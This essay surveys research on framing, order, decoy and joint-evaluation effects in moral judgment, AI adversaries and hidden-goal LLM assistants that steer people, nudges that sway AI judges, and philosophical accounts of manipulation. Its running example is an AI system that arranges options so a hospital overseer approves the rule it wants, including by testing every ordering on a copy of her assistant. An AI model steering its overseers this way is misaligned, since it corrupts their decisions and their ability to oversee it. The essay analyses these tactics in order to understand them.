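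Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. Experts on framing effects presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact, so their answers should have depended less on the wording. The wording should also have mattered just as much in the second problem each person saw, which used the same descriptions, but the answers there were closer to an even split. They concede that there may be another way to interpret the answers as rational.

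Wording, like order, can hint at the speaker's preference. An overseer who hears a trusted colleague describe rule R as "patients decide when to hear" may reasonably infer that the colleague favours it, but a system with an aim of its own could exploit that inference.

The disease problem is an extreme case. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) gives a more typical figure, from 146 experiments with a total of 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive description of a moral choice, such as lives saved, with an equivalent negative one. When different people read the two descriptions, the average effect was d = 0.50, or half a standard deviation. That is roughly the difference between 40% and 60% of people choosing an option.

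The true average is probably smaller, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. McDonald and colleagues saw signs of this in their data. Small studies with weak results were scarce, and many results only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. To correct for this, they estimated that 93 studies were missing and added simulated results for them, which lowered the average to d = 0.22. That is closer to the difference between 45% and 55%. The correction depends on assumptions about what the missing studies would have found, so 0.22 is not exact either.

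Even that figure may not apply to an overseer choosing between prognosis rules, because about 85% of the effects in the analysis came from the disease problem or close variants of it. Choices that did not involve risk to human life had a somewhat smaller average effect (0.43 compared with 0.51, before any correction), but there were only 25 of them, so the difference could be due to chance.

Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, describe a case that is more like the wording of rule R. A shark is swimming towards five swimmers, and a man on a pier can divert it by making a noise, but it would then kill a fisherman. Participants rated whether he should make the noise, and the question ended with "which will result in" followed by either the five swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed. Both endings are true, but each mentions only one result. The ending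 clearly affected laypeople's ratings but had no significant effect on those of moral philosophers.

This was one of five framing effects tested in the same experiment. Another, a version of the disease problem, affected both groups. Across all five, the philosophers were slightly less affected than the laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. Replying to a comment, one of the two researchers acknowledged that the philosophers' advantage in the shark case would not be significant after a correction for testing several effects, but was still willing to bet that a repeat of the study would find it.

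### How many people a change of wording affects

An overseer cannot tell from an average how likely her own answer is to depend on the wording. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, tried to estimate this likelihood from earlier experiments. She was answering the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support.

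In one of Demaree-Cotton's examples, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling to a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When the stranger case came first, 88% of participants thought it was worse to lie to the friend than to the stranger. When the friend case came first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton subtracts one figure from the other and concludes that a randomly chosen person's judgment had a 22% chance of depending on the order. That leaves a 78% chance that it did not, which she considers fairly reliable.

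McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, reject this method because group totals do not show how many individuals would change their answers. In the car example, at least 22% of people would have answered differently under the other order, and the figure would be 46% if as many people as possible moved each way. The totals also do not show whether everyone is equally easy to sway, or whether a few people might be very easy to sway and the rest hardly at all.

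The obvious solution is to test the same people under both wordings, but only 19 of the 109 articles in the meta-analysis reported such tests. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four types of framing effect this way and concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that even if framing leaves most verdicts unchanged, it can affect how strongly people hold them. An overseer who still prefers Q to R, but less firmly than before, might give up Q more readily when next asked to weigh it against another value.

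Demaree-Cotton's calculation has another limitation when an AI system sets the agenda. She notes that the chance that the wording swayed someone depends on which wording they read and which answer they gave. Someone who gave the answer their wording encourages is more likely to have been swayed than someone who gave a different answer. She uses the average for everyone because, in ordinary life, people rarely know what wording might be influencing them or in which direction.

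That makes sense if the wording is more or less random, as it was in these experiments. A system with a goal would choose the order or wording that favours its goal every time. Suppose it wanted philosophers to approve the risky programme and therefore described the programmes in terms of deaths. By the 2015 figures, 79 in 100 would approve, compared with 32 in 100 under the other wording. At least 47 of the 79 approvals, or 59%, would then depend on the system's choice of words. If the effect were as small as the corrected average in the meta-analysis, with approval rates of 55% and 45%, at least 18% of approvals would depend on that choice.

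## Experiments on which options are shown together

An agenda setter can also influence a decision by choosing which options the overseer sees together. In *separate evaluation*, people judge each option on its own, and in *joint evaluation*, they judge options side by side. The two can give opposite results. Suppose one job pays you and your equally qualified coworkers $75,000 each, while another pays you $85,000 and equally qualified coworkers $95,000. People tend to like the first job better when they see one offer at a time, but prefer the second when they see both.

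The usual explanation is *evaluability*, how easily someone can judge an attribute without a comparison. Earning less than your peers immediately seems unfair, but it is hard to tell whether $85,000 is a good salary until you see another one. Sunstein (2018) writes in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that people ignore or play down attributes they cannot assess, but that these attributes may decide the choice in joint evaluation.

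### Killing one person to save a hundred

Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, looked for this effect in moral judgment, in six studies with 719 people. Their dilemmas came in pairs. In one version, someone directly kills one person to save many others. In the other, someone kills one person indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, to save a few. An earlier conference version, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), gives average ratings from 305 people, where a higher number means more morally right:

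| | Direct killing, saves 100 | Indirect killing, saves 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judged separately | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| Judged side by side | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The ranking reversed, but the gap was only 0.09 points when people judged the dilemmas side by side, so joint evaluation mostly removed a clear preference for the indirect killing. The 2024 article reports the same reversal when the same people judged the dilemmas both separately and side by side.

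The other two reversals depended on the form of the question. In a *matching* task, researchers leave one number blank and ask people to fill it in so that both acts are equally right. For example, someone might answer that a direct killing would have to save 40 people to be as right as an indirect killing that saves five. This implies that a direct killing that saves 100 would be better than the indirect one. By this measure, people favoured the direct killing in 92% of pairs, but in only 60% when they chose the better act. In another comparison, people favoured it in 93% of pairs when matching and 53% when rating. When 134 students answered both ways about two weeks apart, they favoured the direct killing in 86% of pairs when matching and 53% when choosing or rating.

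Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, studied a problem closer to the hospital overseer's. They asked laypeople about pairs of programmes for treating an invented cancer, where one programme saved more patients and the other relieved an unpleasant symptom. People favoured the one that saved more patients in 85% of pairs when matching and 60% when choosing or rating.

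In another experiment, people who saw the programmes one at a time rated both kinds as about equally ethical. People who saw them in pairs rated the more effective one higher, by about half a standard deviation. Showing the programmes in pairs therefore created a preference here but did not reverse one. About half the participants failed a comprehension check and were excluded, leaving 126, but including everyone gave substantially the same results.

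### Two boxcars at once

In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (2017), Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues combined two trolley cases into a single decision. Participants could save five workers on one track by dropping a man through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path, or save three workers on the other by diverting a boxcar towards one, but they had time for only one of these acts. Other participants saw just one of the two cases.

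| Act | Chosen when it was the only way to intervene | Chosen when both acts were possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divert the boxcar, saving three | 75.5% | 18.1% |
| Drop the man, saving five | 41% | 45% |

Part of the fall from 75.5% to 18.1% is consistent, because someone willing to divert the boxcar might reasonably prefer to save five people once that becomes possible. But only 41% were willing to drop the man, so if the groups were alike, at least 34.5% would divert the boxcar but not drop him. These people should still have diverted it when both acts were possible, yet only 18.1% of participants did. The share who did nothing was also higher than when diverting was the only possible act (37.2% compared with 24.5%), even though diverting was still available.

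Barak-Corren and colleagues think that joint evaluation makes people look for a principle they can put into words. "Save the most lives" and "never actively cause harm" are easy to state, but the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which would justify diverting the boxcar but not dropping the man, is much harder. In a second experiment, they asked what people would do if their first choice were no longer available. Of the 30 who had chosen to do nothing, 19 said they would drop the man and nine would divert the boxcar. Barak-Corren and colleagues warn that this shows only that most of them preferred to save more lives once doing nothing was ruled out, not that they held the principle against causing harm lightly.

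In a third experiment, people rated how moral each act was. When different people judged each act, diverting scored 6.0 out of 10 and dropping scored 5.0. But people who compared the two directly rated dropping as slightly more moral, by 0.45 points on a scale from −5 to 5.

A system might use this to get a rule rejected. An overseer who would approve rule Q on its own might turn it down if she first saw it beside a harsher rule with a similar justification, because rejecting the harsher rule gives her a principle that also counts against Q.

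### Unger's extra options

The philosopher Peter Unger set out to use grouping to change people's verdicts in the 1990s. He was arguing for a consequentialist ethics, on which it can be right to kill one person to save several. Wiegmann and Meyer (2015), in *When killing the heavy man seems right*, quote his cases in full. An empty trolley will kill six people unless someone uses a remote control to send a heavy man on roller skates into its path. Unger expected most people to reject this. He then added two other ways to save the six:

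| Way to save the six | Deaths |
| --- | --- |
| Divert the trolley onto another line | 3 |
| Divert a light trolley into the first one, so that the weight of its passengers helps derail both | 2 |
| Send the skater into the trolley's path | 1 |

The intermediate options gradually become more like sending the skater. The first is an ordinary switch case. The second also uses a switch, but now the victims' weight helps to stop the trolley, as the skater's does. One fewer person dies with each successive option. Unger predicted that people who saw all the options would prefer sending the skater to doing nothing, and he took this to show that their original objection was misleading them.

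Wiegmann and Meyer first tested his original wording. It left little room for an effect, because 83% of people sent the skater even when the only alternative was to do nothing. They then used a more familiar case, in which someone can push a heavy worker off a bridge to save nine others. With two options, 56% chose to push him. With six options, they report 75%, but that figure leaves out everyone who chose an intermediate option. If we count them, 52% pushed the worker, 17% did nothing and 30% chose something in between. So perhaps nobody changed their mind about pushing, and people who were unwilling to push found an option they liked better than doing nothing.

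Their third experiment is much more convincing because it compares answers to the same two-option question. Only 29% of people approved of pushing when they judged the two-option case first, but 74% did when they judged it just after the six-option case. A system could therefore show an overseer some intermediate options, withdraw them, and still benefit from having shown them.

In a separate test, *To push or not to push* (2015), a majority considered pushing impermissible when there were two options, but an even larger majority considered it permissible when there were five. Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020), in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, tested laypeople and expert moral philosophers. The extra options raised ratings of pushing overall, and the philosophers were no less susceptible than the laypeople. Because participants rated pushing itself, people who preferred an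 intermediate option do not complicate this result as they did the 2015 one.

### Decoys

People might really choose one of Unger's intermediate options. A *decoy* can work even if nobody chooses it. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, asked people to choose between rescue plans after a hurricane. Everyone saw plans A and B twice, with a different third plan each time:

| Plan | First version | Second version |
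| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% chance of saving 25 people | 40% chance of saving 25 people |
| B | 30% chance of saving 33 people | 30% chance of saving 33 people |
| Decoy | 40% chance of saving 22 people | 25% chance of saving 33 people |

A and B are hard to compare. A is more likely to work, but B saves more people if it works, and the expected number of lives saved is almost the same (10 and 9.9). The first decoy is clearly worse than A, because it has the same chance of success and saves three fewer people. It is not so clearly worse than B, because it is more likely to work than B. A is therefore the only plan that is clearly better than another, and someone who can't decide between A and B may choose it for that reason. The second decoy gives B the same advantage. A and B are the same in both versions, so a person who chooses A in the first and B in the second has been inconsistent.

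In the first ethical experiment, 51 students followed the decoy in this way in roughly 10% to 20% of pairs. They usually chose consistently, but when they switched between A and B, about 80% of the switches were in the direction of the decoy, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Decoys that were worse than both plans had no such effect.

Two larger experiments, with 475 and 456 people, used more varied decisions, such as which prisoner to release from an overcrowded jail. The results were uneven. In the first, decoys failed when people chose between cheap boots and boots from a company that treated its workers better, with only about a quarter of the switches following the decoy. Hao and Lewis suspected that the prices were too close together, so most people chose the boots from the better employer. They widened the price gap for the next experiment, and over 80% of the switches followed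 the decoy.

This fits the idea that a decoy works only when people face a conflict they find hard to settle. But the experiments differed in several ways, and the researchers did not measure how torn each person was. In the last experiment, about 80% of people's choices between A and B were the same in both versions, while 10% changed in the direction the decoy favoured and 5% changed in the opposite direction. People answered both versions in one session, so some may have remembered their first answer. Telling people beforehand that some options would be plainly worse than others made no detectable difference.

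People also disagree about which option is the decoy. In one of the jail cases, the intended favourite was a man who had robbed a child to buy medicine for his own sick child, and the decoy was a man who had robbed a child to help a sick parent. For someone who thinks helping a parent is the better excuse, these two swap roles. Hao and Lewis simulated participants using the rankings from an earlier survey of 57 students. The simulation predicted fairly well which cases would produce more reversals, but it predicted too few consistent choices.

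To get the overseer to approve rule Q, a system could try adding a decoy, a version of Q without the follow-up call. This should make her more likely to approve Q if she values the call, but if she finds the call intrusive, she may prefer the decoy.

Even then the effect might be small. In their study with the shark case, Horvath and Wiegmann also tested a decoy on philosophers and laypeople. The decoy's effect on each group was significant only by a lenient statistical test.

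### How well the findings hold up

The matching reversal is the largest of these effects and has been the easiest to repeat, but its size varies a lot. The gap between matching and choosing was 1.26 standard deviations in the first comparison of sacrificial dilemmas and only 0.31 when the same students judged medical programmes both ways. Landy was involved in all of these studies.

Two teams, using different dilemmas, found that preferences reversed between separate and joint evaluation. In both cases, the preference was weak when people saw the options side by side. Several experiments, including the separate 2015 test, found an effect of irrelevant options, although Unger's own wording did not produce a significant result. Decoys worked in all three sets of Hao and Lewis's experiments, but not in every scenario.

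### Does joint evaluation reveal values or construct them?

If joint evaluation reveals what people value, an AI system helps the overseer by putting P, Q and R on one page. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) provides the best recent evidence for this view. In its main experiment, 1,313 participants rated five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent, and they rated the two cases differently 62% of the time. When they judged the cases again, their inconsistency fell by an average of 23% if they saw the cases one at a time, and by 38% if they saw each pair on one screen. The difference between these groups was modest (0.27 standard deviations), but it suggests that people want to treat like cases alike and can do so better when they see that the cases are alike.

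Evaluability supports the same view. A survival rate matters even when people need a comparison to tell whether it is high. An overseer who ignores it when she evaluates an option on its own is probably making a mistake by her own standards, and seeing a second rate beside it would help her.

The best evidence that people construct their values comes from experiments in which they saw the options together throughout. People saw two acts side by side both when matching and when choosing, but they favoured the direct killing much more often when matching. Adding a decoy as a third plan also changes which of the original two people choose, even though both remain visible. If seeing two options together were enough to reveal a settled ranking, neither the type of question nor the decoy should matter.

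Vazquez, Lemli and colleagues (2026), in *Noticing negligence or noticing numbers*, found similar reversals in judgments of how much punishment negligent people deserve. They described the negligence sometimes in words ("was extremely drunk") and sometimes in numbers ("drank eight beers"), and did the same with the harm. In matching tasks, whichever attribute was given as a number tended to have the most influence on the answer. Landy and colleagues conclude that people at least sometimes construct moral judgments in the moment, to suit the task.

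However, a reversal does not prove that someone lacks settled values. Hao and Lewis favour an explanation in which people know what they want but can only roughly estimate how good each option is, so an easy comparison with a decoy gives them some useful evidence. In a parallel experiment with money gambles, the students who followed decoys more often also tended to choose gambles with slightly higher expected winnings. There was no such link for the rescue plans, perhaps because nearly everyone did well on them.

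Both accounts could be true of the same overseer. If she has overlooked that rule R leaves some patients uninformed for months, seeing R beside P may help her correct an error. But the paired cases in *Fallible but improvable* were supposed to get the same answer, whereas P, Q and R serve different values, and wanting to be consistent does not determine how she should weigh honesty against kindness. If she has not decided that, her judgment of a rule may depend on which options appear beside it, and a system that drafts the options can choose which ones she sees.

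## Experiments in which an AI system steers people's choices

In the experiments described so far, researchers picked an order, a wording or a set of options and then measured its effect. An AI system could instead start from a target result and search for an arrangement that produces it, which would require predicting how people respond to each arrangement.

### Learning how people choose, then steering them

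Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, showed how a system could acquire that knowledge. They first trained a neural network to predict people's next choices in a simple task, using records of people doing the task under normal conditions. They then trained a second system, the adversary, against this model, rewarding it whenever the model behaved as the researchers wanted. The adversary interacted with real people only after training, because training took far more trials than volunteers could provide.

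In one task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, an AI adversary decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 smiles to each square over the whole task. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time.

In simulations, the adversary rewarded the target early on. Once a person had settled on it, the adversary put smiles on the other square, where the person would not see them. Some people tended to try the other square, get nothing and go straight back to the target, so the adversary put a smile on the other square just after they had left it. These tactics depended on knowing how people behave. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm instead of human data got the model of human choice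 to pick the target 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on human data.

Another task is closer to agenda-setting, because the adversary controlled only the order. Participants had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and do nothing when they saw a rare one. Over 350 trials, the adversary could control when the rare symbols appeared but not how many there were. It placed more of them towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but spread them out enough to keep people from becoming alert. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary had no information about the individual participant, and its order was based on other people's behaviour. However, it caused lapses of attention rather than changes in what people prefer.

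The last task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, participants could hand over some of their money, which the experimenters tripled, and the adversary decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings gave back a lot at first to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the final round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to train an adversary to equalise earnings, and it narrowed the gap between its earnings and the participants'.

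In the squares task and the investment game, the adversary changed what people got for their choices, which an AI system that drafts hospital rules can't normally do. None of the three tasks made people choose between conflicting values.

*Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 conference paper by George, Iyer and colleagues, examines what this kind of steering does to people. It models behaviour in the squares and space-bar tasks with networks of four internal units, small enough to work out where a person's preference would settle if the same thing kept happening. For a run of unrewarded choices in the squares task, that settling point moved from −0.24 under ordinary conditions to +1.11 with the adversary. If these figures are log-odds, the chance of picking a particular square rose from about 44% to 75%. The paper concludes that the adversary changes people's whole pattern of responses instead of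 pushing them one choice at a time.

People's behavior before the steering partly predicted their susceptibility to it (r = −0.60). The roughly 36% who resisted had been close to indifferent at the start. So undecided people may not always be the easiest to steer, although being indifferent between two squares is very different from being torn between honesty and kindness.

George and colleagues also propose a way to detect the steering. An auditor would fit one of these small networks to each user's record of choices and raise an alarm if the resting point drifted outside the range found in people who aren't being steered. That could work for an app with millions of logged choices and rewards, but an overseer who approves a single prognosis rule leaves almost no record to audit.

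### Assistants with hidden goals

Most experiments with language models instead test whether a model can talk people into a choice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people considered hypothetical problems that were either financial, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had four options. The researchers designed one to be the best and the other three to be harmful in some way. Participants rated all four, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

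All three assistants ran on GPT-4o and had access to the user's personality traits. One tried to benefit the user. Another had a hidden goal, with 100 points for getting the user to favour a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. The third had the same hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
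| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial: towards a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: towards a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The count of shifts towards harmful options includes people who moved from one harmful option to another. Even the neutral assistant left a fair number of people worse off, but assistants with a hidden goal did so at least twice as often.

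The website showed every participant all four options in shuffled order, so the difference must come from what the assistants said, not from how the options were arranged. Sabour and colleagues classified the replies of the assistant that had the list of tactics. In financial conversations, 46% of its replies used charm, pleasant associations or guilt, another 39% drew attention away from a drawback or presented it as a benefit, and 4% made something up. In emotional conversations, the figures were 66%, 23% and 2%.

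Drawing attention away from a drawback is a little like setting an agenda within a conversation. One example given to the assistant begins "Let's not focus on the price right now." But the percentages measure only how often the assistant used each tactic. The assistant without the list was just as effective, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from arguments and how much from emotional appeals.

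Few people seemed to notice the influence. In the financial conversations, 13% of people whose assistant had only a hidden goal mentioned signs of influence without being asked, compared with 29% of those whose assistant also had the tactics. Most people in both groups still called their assistant helpful.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran a much larger test at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro had the hidden goal of changing their minds about public policies, investments or food supplements. Some participants talked to a version instructed to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and others to a version instructed not to deceive. A comparison group instead read cards that also favoured one side.

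In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one manipulative cue when the model was told to use them, and 8.8% when it was given only the goal. The two versions were about equally effective on policy, and both influenced people more than the cards did. On investments, the version told to use cues did significantly better than the other on only one of four measures. The number of manipulative phrases therefore seems to be a poor predictor of whether a model will change people's minds.

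The supplement task looks most like a value conflict, because one product worked better and the other had a lower risk of side effects. When instructed to use manipulative cues, Gemini reversed more people's preferences than the cards did. When given only the goal, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Neither version significantly changed whether people gave up bonus money for a trial of the product or asked to see a health adviser. Akbulut and colleagues did not measure how torn people were between effectiveness and safety.

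They also exclude nudging (changes to how a choice is set up) from their definition of manipulation, and none of the eight cues they count involves the order or selection of options. Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its tests of its models for harmful manipulation on these evaluations, and it has added an exploratory danger threshold for that ability to its safety framework. A model that steered people only by rearranging their options could pass such a test.

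*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses a broader definition of manipulation, which includes structuring information in ways that undermine an informed decision. It compared leading models in several settings and found that a model's rank in one setting did not carry over to another. So a model that rarely manipulates people in a sales conversation might still do so when it drafts options for an overseer.

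More capable models seem to be more persuasive. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that more capable models were generally better at shifting opinions on nine controversial topics, and that advanced reasoning models did best. A talk, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, describes a study of 77,000 people in which larger models were also more persuasive, although extra training could make small open models as persuasive as the leading ones. It is unknown whether the ability to arrange choices improves in the same way.

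### Changing the wording or the options

A few experiments come closer to testing an agenda. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) showed 120 people neutral AI replies and replies with similar content that appealed to authority, urgency, majority opinion or the common good. Appeals to authority had the largest effect, scoring 0.58 on a 0-to-1 index of "behavioural vulnerability", compared with 0.22 for neutral replies. The team devised this index, which mixes compliance with trust and emotional reactions, so it is hard to say how many decisions changed. Citing an expert institution also adds a new claim, so those replies differed from the neutral ones in more than wording.

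*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the overseer's situation, because its participants really were undecided. The researchers asked 192 people aged 18 to 28 to describe an important decision between two options, A and B, that they were unsure about. Most participants then talked to one or more AI avatars of themselves, 30 years older and speaking in their own cloned voice. Each avatar spoke as if it had taken one of the options and described how life had turned out. The researchers varied which options got an avatar. One group also met an avatar for a third option, C, which the system had invented from the person's stated goals. For example, someone torn between becoming a doctor and an engineer might hear from a professor of bioengineering.

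| Options with an avatar | Change measured | With avatars | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| B | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| A and B | Moved to either | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| A, B and C | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

Each group had only about 38 people, and the differences in the top two rows could be due to chance (p = 0.068 and 0.054). The result for new options is statistically stronger (eight of 40 people compared with one of 37). But nobody had told the comparison group about option C, so they could choose something new only if they thought of it themselves. A fairer test would have described C to them without an avatar. C may also have been a good idea, in which case the system helped the people who chose it.

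Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured "decisional conflict" with a standard questionnaire. A high score can come from unclear values, a lack of information or distress, so it doesn't show which values were in conflict. The researchers also don't single out the score as a predictor of switching. Participants spent at least seven minutes talking to the avatars, so persuasion may account for much of the effect.

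No published experiment seems to have measured people's unresolved value conflicts and then let an AI system control only the order, wording or grouping of their options. The space-bar task, in which the adversary controlled only the order, didn't involve participants' values. The young adults had real dilemmas, but the system did much more than arrange their options.

### When the judge is a model

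An overseer with too many options to read might ask an AI model to compare them first, and a company might let a model approve routine requests by itself. An agenda setter would then have to steer the model, which may be easier than steering a person.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models as shopping assistants. Each model had two product pages open and had to put the better product in the cart. Some pairs of products were ordinary, some had the same rating, and some had the same rating and price. The table shows how many percentage points more likely a product was to be chosen if the model viewed it first. A negative number means the product viewed second had the advantage.

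| Chooser | Ordinary pairs | Same rating and price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −47.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −23.5 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −5.1 |
| o3 | +13.4 | −4.1 |
| People | +4.0 | Not tested |

The order of the products significantly affected 13 of the 17 models when the ratings matched, and the same 13 when the prices matched too. All 13 except GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the product they viewed second. Gemini 2.5 Pro had roughly a 26% chance of choosing the first product and a 74% chance of choosing the second. GPT-5, o3 and two Llama 4 models showed no clear order effect on matched products, though GPT-5 favoured the first of two ordinary products.

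Order barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices unless the products' ratings and prices matched, presumably because it then had little else to base a choice on. The overseer's rules, by contrast, are hard to compare because they differ so much. The figure for people comes from 30 participants who saw only ordinary pairs, so the experiment does not show whether they would also have relied on order when the products matched.

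Short labels such as "best seller" also strongly influenced many of the models. When two products had the same rating and price, a label raised a product's chance of being chosen by an average of 62 percentage points with GPT-4o, 56 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 53 with GPT-5. The people in the study shifted by about 10 points on ordinary pairs. When Cherep and colleagues told six of the models that the user did not trust expert recommendations, expert labels had almost no effect. When told that the user valued them highly, the models followed the labels almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings. Telling a model about the user's preferences can therefore protect it from one kind of influence, but may also lead it to ignore other information.

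*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a later study by some of the same researchers, in which 14 models, including some from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families, played a game that people had also played. Players chose between baskets of hidden prizes and could pay to reveal the prizes. When the game preselected a basket, people kept it 88% of the time, while several models kept it 99% to 100% of the time. When the game made it cheaper to reveal unhelpful information, 57% of people's choices followed it, compared with 83% to 100% for most of the models. Models that reasoned for longer behaved more like people, but the researchers estimate that they could cost 30 to 100 times as much to run.

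Much of this evidence comes from one research group. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which gives a formal account of presentation designed to steer AI agents, also cites that group's work for the claim that agents are more susceptible than people. Both comparisons with people include no models newer than 2025, so they don't measure how well the newest models resist.

Material that a model reads before deciding can also change its choice. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) tested eight models on choices between a more cautious and a less cautious action. After passive exposure to negative material, they chose the less cautious action between 0.5% and 40% of the time, depending on the model. After positive material, the range was 59% to 83%, so the majority choice reversed in all eight models.

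An agenda setter can also test a judge more easily when the judge is a model. A person may remember an earlier test, but anyone with access to the same model can give it the same options repeatedly without it remembering earlier attempts. The setter would not need to build a model of the judge from other people's data, as Dezfouli and his co-authors did. Three prognosis rules can be ordered in only six ways, so a system trying to get rule Q approved could try all six on a copy of the overseer's assistant and then submit the rules in the order that worked best.

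## When arranging choices counts as manipulation

Every agenda has an order and wording that can influence an overseer, so influence alone does not make an AI system manipulative. An overseer with an unresolved value conflict may have no preference among the prognosis rules, so the common complaint that manipulation leads people away from what they wanted may not apply.

Economists have the same problem with nudges, which steer people without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, judge nudges by people's "purified" preferences, meaning what people would want if they reasoned without errors. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that, according to behavioural economics, people have no stable ranking of options to purify.

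Suppose two hospitals each have an AI system that asks an overseer to choose between rules Q and R, and then between the winner and rule P. One, the clarity system, uses this order because Q and R both give patients time, which makes them easy to compare. The other, the partisan system, uses it to get P approved, having worked out that the rule introduced last usually wins. Both overseers read the same words in the same order, and both approve P. Intuitively, only the partisan system manipulated its overseer, but it is hard to say why.

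### Influence that works against reasoning

Robert Noggle surveys the main accounts of manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Taken literally, this definition covers subliminal messages but not guilt trips. It also excludes the partisan system, because the overseer thinks about every question. A broader version that counts all non-rational influence would include dressing up for a job interview.

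A better version is that manipulation makes people reason worse. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. This can apply even when P (telling patients everything at once) is admissible. Approving P is then not a mistake, but the overseer approved it partly because it came last, which is not a reason to choose it.

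But the clarity system's overseer approved P for the same bad reason, so Renzo can separate the two systems only by their intentions. Michael Klenk separates them by how much care they take, because he thinks a manipulator disregards whether a method of influence reveals reasons to the other person. The clarity system chose its order to help the overseer see the reasons, while the partisan system would have used any order that produced P.

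Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery, which gets someone to believe something false, feel an unsuitable emotion or misdirect their attention. A system might trick the overseer by making her pay too much attention to kindness. But she has not settled how much attention kindness deserves, so it is hard to say whether she is paying too much. The trickery is clearer if the partisan system lets her believe it chose the order for her benefit.

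A third group treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging. Neither hospital's system kept asking about a rule until the overseer accepted it, but a system that did would be manipulating her on this account, even if it hid nothing and the rule was no worse than the one she had.

### Hidden influence and hidden aims

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not conscious of and could not easily become aware of. This fits order effects well. In the shipwreck experiment, most people said the first case had not affected their judgment of the second. But the order was equally hard to notice at both hospitals, so this definition does not distinguish between the two systems.

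Radim Belohrad instead holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. The partisan system fits this description if it poses as a neutral assistant, but the clarity system doesn't, so on his view it isn't manipulative. Noggle objects that people commonly call it manipulation when a teenager nags for a new phone, even though the teenager hides nothing.

Telling the overseer the aim may not be enough to protect her. Suppose the partisan system says that it put P last to make her more likely to approve P. The order might still sway her, since the philosophers who already knew about framing effects were no less affected by them. If that would still be manipulation, secrecy can't be the only thing that makes the ordering manipulative.

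### What the overseer would object to

In 1980, the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed a two-part test for manipulation. He asked whether an influence is deceptive, and whether it goes against the "putative will" of the people subject to it, roughly what they would presumably want. The second part suggests asking whether the overseer would reject the influence if she learned about it.

This account works better than the others for someone who cannot rank the rules, because she may still have firm views about how a system should question her. She would probably appreciate the clarity system's order but object to the partisan system's reason for choosing the same order.

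Sarah Buss doubts that autonomous people would reject manipulation in general. She points out that courtship often involves a good deal of it, and that much of it is harmless or even valuable. Defenders of the link between manipulation and autonomy can answer that the kinds autonomous people would accept are not wrong.

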